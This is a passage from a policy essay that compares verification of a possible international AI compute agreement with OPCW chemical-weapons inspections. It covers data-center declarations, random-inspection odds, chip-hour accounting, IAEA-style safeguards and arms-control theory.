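Calendar years would be a bad way to count training. On the same assumptions as before, Hall 1 would take about 146 days to perform 10^26 operations. A run that started in mid-October would reach that total in March, but the operations performed in each calendar year would be below it. A multipurpose plant that makes thiodiglycol in December and January can stay below an annual threshold in the same way. BIS avoided the problem by counting each run as a whole.

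Counting hardware on a single date could also be misleading. A company could lower its year-end count by moving 2,000 accelerators out of Hall 1 in December and back in January. Declaring the highest number held at any time in the quarter would prevent this with little extra work, since the company has to keep an inventory anyway.

Forecasts would also work for data center construction and large purchases, which companies plan long in advance, but they would work less well for cloud rentals. An unplanned campaign at a Schedule 2 plant requires five days' notice, but a cloud customer may be able to rent hundreds of accelerators the same afternoon. A rule could require notice only when a customer rents more than, say, 1,000 accelerators for more than a month. Baker and colleagues focus on thousands of chips over several months, which suggests that such a rule would miss little of importance.

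### A short form for capability and a longer one for activity

An agreement on data centers could follow the CWC in requiring detailed declarations for some sites and only a short form for others, as the CWC does with listed chemicals and its one-page form for OCPF sites. The counterpart of an OCPF would be a hall with many accelerators whose operator isn't doing any of the AI work the agreement covers.

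A short form for Hall 3 might give its location, the companies that run machines there, the number of accelerators as a range, and the speed of the network. It wouldn't name customers or describe their work. If the AI company were training large models in Hall 1, a longer form might add the dates of each run, the number of operations, and any runs planned for the coming months. As at a mixed chemical plant, the company would file both forms, and nobody would have to decide what the hall was mainly for.

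This division may suit data centers better than chemical plants. The number of accelerators reflects a site's real capability much more closely than the tonnage on an OCPF form does. A company that used all 8,000 accelerators for a chatbot could switch them to training a new model without buying any equipment, if the network was fast enough.

A broader counterpart to the OCPF category could also cover halls that have enough power and cooling for accelerators but don't contain any. The 5-megawatt rule that Scher and Thiergart considered would cover them. But an empty hall is only a threat if someone can get the chips, and a register of chips would show them arriving. Declaring these halls would therefore mostly add paperwork, unless the register had large gaps.

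The longer form could become much longer than any in the CWC. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require a developer to give an international body supervised access to all its training code and data before a training run of more than 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing. Under the CWC, a chemical company declares how much it makes and for what purpose, but it doesn't have to hand over its recipes.

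### Objections to declaring data centers

One objection is that declarations would take companies too much time. BIS estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 330 hours each if divided among 15 companies. That is small for firms that own 100,000 accelerators, but the number of sites grows quickly at lower thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough for about 100.

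These figures include data centers with no accelerators, so they are probably higher than the number of sites that would declare. For comparison, the OPCW had about 4,300 inspectable OCPF sites a decade ago. A declaration threshold of several thousand accelerators therefore looks manageable with a short form. A threshold of 16 accelerators might not be, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect it to be hard to enforce.

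Secrecy is a more serious objection. A company's rivals would like to know how many accelerators it has and when it plans its next training run. Governments also have data centers they don't want to describe to anyone. BIS called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. American law would have kept the answers confidential within the government, but an international declaration would have to share information outside it.

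Ranges and short forms would help protect commercial secrets, as they do for chemical plants. The EU's energy rules exempt defence sites, which is harmless for electricity, but the same exemption in an agreement about dangerous AI would leave out some of the places other states worry about most. Scher and colleagues propose that sensitive facilities rely more on automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less access. Harack and colleagues hope to go further, with equipment that could check computations without revealing them, but states would first have to build it and agree to trust it.

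A third difficulty is that computing thresholds become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, whereas thirty tonnes of phosgene is as dangerous today as it was in 1993. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to the bureau's use of computing thresholds. Even people who favour them accept that a fixed number won't last.

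Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the thresholds regularly. The panel could test new models on a broad set of tasks and lower the threshold when a new model matched earlier ones using less computing. They note that the European Commission can already update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without going back to the full Parliament. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

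Quick procedures don't settle whether to raise or lower the thresholds, however. BIS expected more companies to pass its thresholds as the industry grew, and suggested that updates might limit how many had to report, which implies raising them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect thresholds to fall, because better methods will let smaller clusters do dangerous things. If both are right, the parties to an agreement will have to either accept a growing list of sites or gradually miss sites the agreement was meant to cover.

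Lower thresholds also make it harder to find operators who don't declare. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can still find most data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is deliberately hiding them, but detection becomes much harder below that size. On the invented campus, outsiders would probably notice the three halls together but have much more trouble identifying Hall 2 alone, which would look from the outside like any other building full of servers.

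## Would random inspection work for data centers, and where does the comparison fail?

Suppose an AI agreement had registered 1,000 data centers and its inspectorate could make 40 visits a year. These numbers are illustrative, but the 4 per cent inspection rate is close to the OPCW's for OCPF sites.

If the inspectorate drew sites evenly, each would have a 4 per cent chance of a visit in any one year and about an 18 per cent chance over five years. The odds change a good deal if it copies the way the OPCW divides first visits between the top, middle and bottom thirds of its ranking (85, 10 and 5 per cent):

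| Sites | Visits a year | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, even draw | 40 | 4 per cent | 18 per cent |
| Top third | 34 | 10 per cent | 42 per cent |
| Middle third | 4 | 1.2 per cent | 6 per cent |
| Bottom third | 2 | 0.6 per cent | 3 per cent |

These figures assume that sites stay in the same third and that each year's draw is independent of the others. If inspectors never returned to a site within the five years, they would reach 170 of the 333 top sites, or 51 per cent. The table also leaves out the OPCW's preference for countries with few sites.

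### What the draw would deter

A company that broke the rules at one top-third site for five years would face a 42 per cent chance of at least one visit. That might be enough to deter it, if inspectors could recognise the violation. If they recognised it on only half of visits, the chance of being caught would fall to about 23 per cent.

A single training run is much harder to catch. Even if it kept a top-third site busy for 146 days, like the run of 10^26 operations in Hall 1 of the invented campus, a team would have only about a 4 per cent chance of arriving during those days. The random draw would therefore do little to deter such a run unless inspectors who came later could still find out what the machines had been doing.

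Inspectors are more likely to visit a site involved in a violation when the violation involves many sites. If a government used ten data centers from the top third for a secret project, inspectors would have about a 66 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them within a year. But the draw, like the OPCW's, can't select an undeclared site.

Random selection works better inside a data center than between data centers. Suppose 800 of the 8,000 accelerators in Hall 1 are working on an undeclared model. If inspectors could check 50 accelerators at random, they would have a 99.5 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 800. If only 80 were involved, the chance would still be about 40 per cent.

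*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes one way to carry out random inspections remotely. An auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

### A relevance score for data centers

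The OPCW's A15 score would be a poor way to rank data centers. If an inspectorate counted halls instead of plants and accelerators instead of tonnes, and kept the other factors equal, a campus with 5,000 accelerators in four halls would score 24. A single hall with 100,000 accelerators would score 1, because the formula gives the largest producers no more weight than the smallest.

Bulk chemical plants may be hard to convert, but an operator can use a very large cluster for almost anything. The largest clusters also matter most, because developers need them to train the most capable models. The product group factor has no good equivalent either, because last year's mix of computing jobs is weak evidence of what the same accelerators could run next month.

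A score for data centers might use these factors instead:

| Factor | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Number of accelerators, adjusted for speed | It measures capability directly, so the largest sites should get the most weight |
| Speed of the links within and between halls | Fast links make it easier to use many accelerators for one job |
| Spare power and cooling | The operator could add accelerators quickly |
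| Computing time that the declared jobs don't explain | A large gap may point to an undeclared job |
| Amount of other computing on the site | Ordinary servers make power use and activity harder to interpret |
| Time since the last visit | Operators shouldn't be able to count on being left alone |

The first three factors change slowly, and inspectors can check them on site. The fourth would probably be the most useful, but only if the inspectorate had reliable records of computing time.

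Even a good score would help little if the inspectorate sorted sites into thirds. Suppose the register contains 10 sites with 100,000 accelerators each, 90 with 10,000 and 900 with 1,000. The top third would include 233 of the smallest sites. If scores mattered as little within the thirds as they do within the OPCW's pools, each of these small sites would be about as likely to get a visit as one with 100,000 accelerators. The last column shows an alternative, which is to visit the ten largest sites every year and divide the other 30 visits in proportion to the number of accelerators.

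| Sites | Share of all accelerators | Expected visits a year, sorted into thirds | Expected visits a year, by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 with 100,000 accelerators | 36 per cent | 1 | 10 |
| 90 with 10,000 accelerators | 32 per cent | 9 | 15 |
| 900 with 1,000 accelerators | 32 per cent | 30 | 15 |

Weighting visits by size is clearly better here. Each of the smallest sites would have only a 1.7 per cent chance of being visited in a given year, which might tempt a developer to spread a secret training run over many of them. But if the developer used 100 small sites, inspectors would have an 81 per cent chance of visiting at least one within a year. They might still find it difficult to recognise a hundredth of a training run.

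A per-country limit like the CWC's would hinder random inspection of data centers. If one country had most of the accelerators, a cap of 20 visits would send half of the inspectors to other countries.

### Changing jobs, leaving traces and working from afar

A batch plant has to stop for cleaning and re-piping before it can switch products, but a data center operator can switch from running a weather simulation to training a model by changing the software, probably within minutes. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that slower conversion makes civilian and military uses easier to tell apart, and that computing power allocated to climate modelling can also support simulations for military planning.

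This difference makes verification harder. An operator could end a forbidden training run well within the five days' notice that OCPF sites receive. Notice would interfere less with a hardware count, because removing thousands of accelerators takes trucks and people and leaves empty racks behind.

Inspectors would also lack the most direct evidence they have at chemical plants, where they can look for mustard gas in a drain months after the reaction. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors at an AI data center would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computations. Computing leaves other evidence, such as activity logs, power records and the trained model, but an operator may be able to delete or falsify files more easily than remove every residue from a waste tank.

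Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, conclude that inspections could probably detect unauthorised training only if the chips kept activity logs. For now, the lack of traces makes verification harder than in chemistry. Trustworthy logs could make it easier, because a steel vessel keeps no record of what it has made.

Someone has to load a chemical reactor on site, but the people who train a model may be in another country, and the data center's staff may not know what they are doing. A trained model is also easier to remove, because it can be sent over a network, while a useful quantity of mustard gas has to leave by road or rail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests joint monitoring of the gates through which chips enter and leave, and notes that monitoring network traffic may also be desirable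 to keep models from leaving improperly.

But inspectors can also work remotely. A meter or camera inside a data center could keep sending data even when inspectors couldn't travel, if the host government allowed it and the inspectors could trust the equipment.

### Balancing hours instead of tonnes

The closest equivalent to a mass balance is an account of chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one accelerator running for an hour. The 8,000 accelerators in Hall 1 can provide about 70 million chip-hours a year. If the declared jobs used 60 million and the machines stood idle for 5 million, the operator would have to explain the other 5 million, or about 570 accelerators running all year.

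Computing time is in some ways easier to account for than thiodiglycol. Nobody can store it unused, so there is no stock to measure at the end of the year, and nobody can buy more of it without getting access to more machines. Baker and colleagues add that cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, and that electricity meters on the servers could help count chip-hours. They consider computing easier to account for than the data, algorithms or people that AI development also needs, because the chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of space.

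But a chip can do twice as much useful work in one hour as in another. Suppose an operator declares that a job ran at 30 per cent of the chips' top speed for 1,000 hours. If it really ran at 50 per cent, which Baker and colleagues describe as common in training, it would have taken 600 hours, leaving 400 for something else. Inspectors could assume that every job runs efficiently, but then an honest company with poor engineers would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest giving such companies technical help.

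Checks on a data center's total power use are much less reliable when the site has mixed uses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that these checks become difficult when AI chips share the site with other chips, or when old chips share it with new ones.

For jobs that aren't AI, such as weather simulations, Baker and colleagues list several options. The operator could move the work to ordinary processors, or inspectors could examine the program if it isn't sensitive. Inspectors could also classify the job from its code or from how data moves between chips, or someone could develop a special check for that kind of program. A cloud provider with hundreds of customers might need all of these, so chip-hour accounts seem easier than mass balances at an AI-only site and harder at a mixed one.

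### Fast change, but few owners

The OPCW can use two-year-old production data to choose which chemical plants to inspect, because most plants stay where they are. A data center that matters for AI today might not have existed two years ago, so an inspectorate would need newer data and would have to revise its procedures more often.

Faster technical change also makes what inspectors measure a less reliable guide to what they care about. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that some models gain new abilities by doing more computing when they answer a question, without a new training run. An inspector could confirm that a company had declared every large training run correctly and still miss these abilities. Technical change therefore makes verification harder, more so for rules about dangerous abilities than for rules about hardware.

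The main difference in favour of data centers is that they have fewer owners. Belfield argues that international rules for the most advanced AI could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states. The OPCW, by contrast, has to deal with thousands of OCPF sites in about 80 countries.

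Belfield's argument depends on progress continuing to require ever more computing. If developers can train leading models on smaller or more widely scattered clusters, the number of relevant owners will grow. A short list of owners also makes each government's cooperation more important. If two or three governments host most of the largest clusters, any one of them can wreck the inspection system by refusing access, whereas the OPCW could carry on most of its work without any one small member.

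### What could replace chemical samples?

Researchers have proposed several technical checks. Baker and colleagues describe security features inside chips that would log the chips' activity, network devices that would compare the traffic between chips with the declared job, and sensors that would measure things like power use. Inspectors could also repeat randomly chosen parts of a declared training run on a small cluster that both sides trust, to see whether the results match.

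These checks could protect secrets much as the OPCW's "blinded" chemical analysis does. The equipment could report as little as whether the operator had complied, without showing the model, data or code. Unlike the chemical instruments, though, many of these devices don't exist yet, and others need much more testing. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress.

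Methods that rely on people could start sooner. Large AI projects often involve hundreds of employees, so inspectors could interview staff and governments could protect those who report violations. How well this would work depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are to the employer or the state.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* goes further and recommends technology that monitors computations in real time and ideally prevents violations. This would solve the problem of inspectors arriving after a run has ended. But a device that can stop a forbidden computation might also let someone shut down a rival's data center, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

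They also describe how an inspectorate could respond to unclear evidence by asking for clarification, then temporarily selecting more of the suspected operator's sites, chips or jobs for random checks, and in an extreme case demanding that the operator switch off some machines during the investigation. A data center regime seems to have little reason to copy the rule that keeps the OPCW from inspecting an OCPF site just because its declaration looks odd.

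### The case for an inspectorate like the OPCW

In June 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre published *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. The paper proposes a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it works with industry. It examines 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. International organisations supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of the multilateral cases but only 5 per cent of the bilateral ones. They used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

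These figures show what governments agreed to, not necessarily what worked best. Still, the reasoning behind them is plausible. Dozens of states can't easily organise inspections of one another, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

The proposal has three parts. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud use, along with data that companies volunteer. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked odd or a member state asked, and would routinely visit the most important facilities. Finally, certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, because governments rarely want to accuse a country with a powerful ally.

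An automatic trigger might work better than the CWC's unused challenge inspections. But someone would have to decide how large an anomaly must be to trigger a visit, and governments would probably fight over that threshold instead. The reasons for a visit also don't include random selection, so the operator of a small site with normal-looking data might reasonably expect never to see an inspector. Reserving even a few of the 40 visits for a random draw among such sites would remove that expectation and leave most visits for other sites.

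Andersson Sundén and colleagues see three limits to the comparison. AI changes every 6 to 24 months, while most of the CWC's 1997 procedures still apply. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW loses experience because it limits its staff to seven years. An AI inspectorate with similar rules would struggle to hire people who could recognise a disguised training run.

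The third limit is that data center inspectors may also have to judge whether a particular model is dangerous, without a list of dangerous models comparable to the Convention's schedules of chemicals. This is a harder problem than the dual use of accelerators, which can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Contrasting accelerators with sarin, which has no civilian use, exaggerates the difference because it compares equipment with a finished weapon. A better match for a cluster is a flexible batch plant, which the OPCW already inspects.

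Al Ramiah and colleagues also take the OPCW as a model and would combine records from chips and cloud providers with site audits and challenge inspections. They consider precursor controls a strong analogy for controls on computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites that view but cautions that every such comparison has significant limits. One limit is that a precursor becomes part of the weapon, so a shortage in the accounts may be a sign of diversion, whereas an accelerator stays in its rack after training a forbidden model, so counting accelerators would not reveal the misuse.

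### The case for nuclear safeguards

Belfield prefers to borrow from the IAEA, because the most advanced AI depends on infrastructure that is large, expensive, easy to count and in few hands. The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* (2026) gives the similar reason that both systems depend on tracking one scarce resource, fissile material in one case and chips in the other.

The IAEA also visits sites much more often. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two per facility. At that rate, the register of 1,000 data centers would need over 2,000 a year instead of 40. That would be expensive, but it might be affordable for only the largest sites.

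Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assessed 24 of the IAEA's tools. Under one of them, each nuclear facility submits an inventory of all its material. The AI version would be a confidential list of a data center's chips, processors, memory, network equipment and cooling systems. Krawec rates this as hardly feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand it. Krawec rates a shared database of public information on AI as much more feasible, since researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

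However, nuclear accounting has the same limitation as precursor control. A complete inventory would show where the chips are, but not what they have computed. This matters less if the agreement limits how many chips a company may own. Baker and colleagues say that for such a rule, inspectors need only check the declared ownership and look for hidden clusters.

The two models are also less distinct than they seem, since the OPCW was itself modelled on the IAEA, as Wasil and colleagues note in their case studies. An AI inspectorate could combine them, using nuclear-style inventories for the largest clusters and chemical-style random selection for the many smaller ones.

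### Is AI in the "dead zone" of arms control?

The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe take a more sceptical view. Their 2023 article, *Dual Use Deception*, argues that two features of a technology affect whether states can agree to control it. One is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. The other is integration, or how widely armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely used.

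They tested this on 24 technologies:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Military use easy to recognise | Long-range missiles since the 1970s: few technical obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| Military use hard to recognise | Nuclear and chemical technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and modern satellites: almost no agreements |

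They call the bottom right cell the "dead zone". The only agreement they count there is the ban on biological weapons, which has serious verification problems. Chemical technology falls outside the dead zone because chemical weapons have a narrow military role, so an inspector at a dye works learns little about a country's other forces. Industry uses chemicals everywhere, though, which is why companies pressed for rules to protect their trade secrets.

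Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses their theory to conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. A mixed-use data center looks like an especially hard case, because inspectors checking one training run may be working near a bank's records or an intelligence agency's programs.

But the theory fits AI models better than the hardware. Vaynman and Volpe studied weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and deliberately left out components such as microprocessors. They say that including these components would have strengthened their results, because no agreements limit them, but also that states had little reason to seek any. Hickey applies the theory to each stage of AI development and finds computing power the most promising place to tell military and civilian uses apart, even though the same machines can serve both.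 Daley writes that large clusters sit "uneasily between the cases", since they are visible industrial installations that may do commercial and military work side by side.

Technologies can also move from one cell to another. Talks on freezing long-range missiles failed in 1964, partly because military and space rockets used the same launch sites. By the early 1970s, the superpowers were putting their missiles in underground silos, and missiles became easy to tell apart from space rockets. Governments could try something similar by keeping the largest AI clusters in separate buildings, as Scher and colleagues recommend. This would protect a bank's servers from inspectors and make power use easier to interpret, but it wouldn't separate military AI from civilian AI.

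Other critics reject the comparison altogether. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) describes chemical and biological weapons as verifiable because inspectors can observe facilities, and AI as unverifiable because it is software. This overlooks data centers, which are also facilities. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons, because AI is a general-purpose technology and countries compete over its inputs. This objection is stronger against caps than against declarations, since one of the inputs NIPP lists is computing power, which a register could count.

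Daley worries that better monitoring may not lead to agreement. Data that reveals a forbidden run may also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, and future AI systems may extract even more from the same records. Governments might therefore restrict what inspectors receive, which would leave more doubt about compliance and lead the other side to demand more access. Daley wants equipment that separates evidence of compliance from all other information and lets the inspected country check what left the building, but thinks it is unproven against a hostile state.

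The number of inspections can become part of the same dispute. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Neither figure came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that required on-site inspections.
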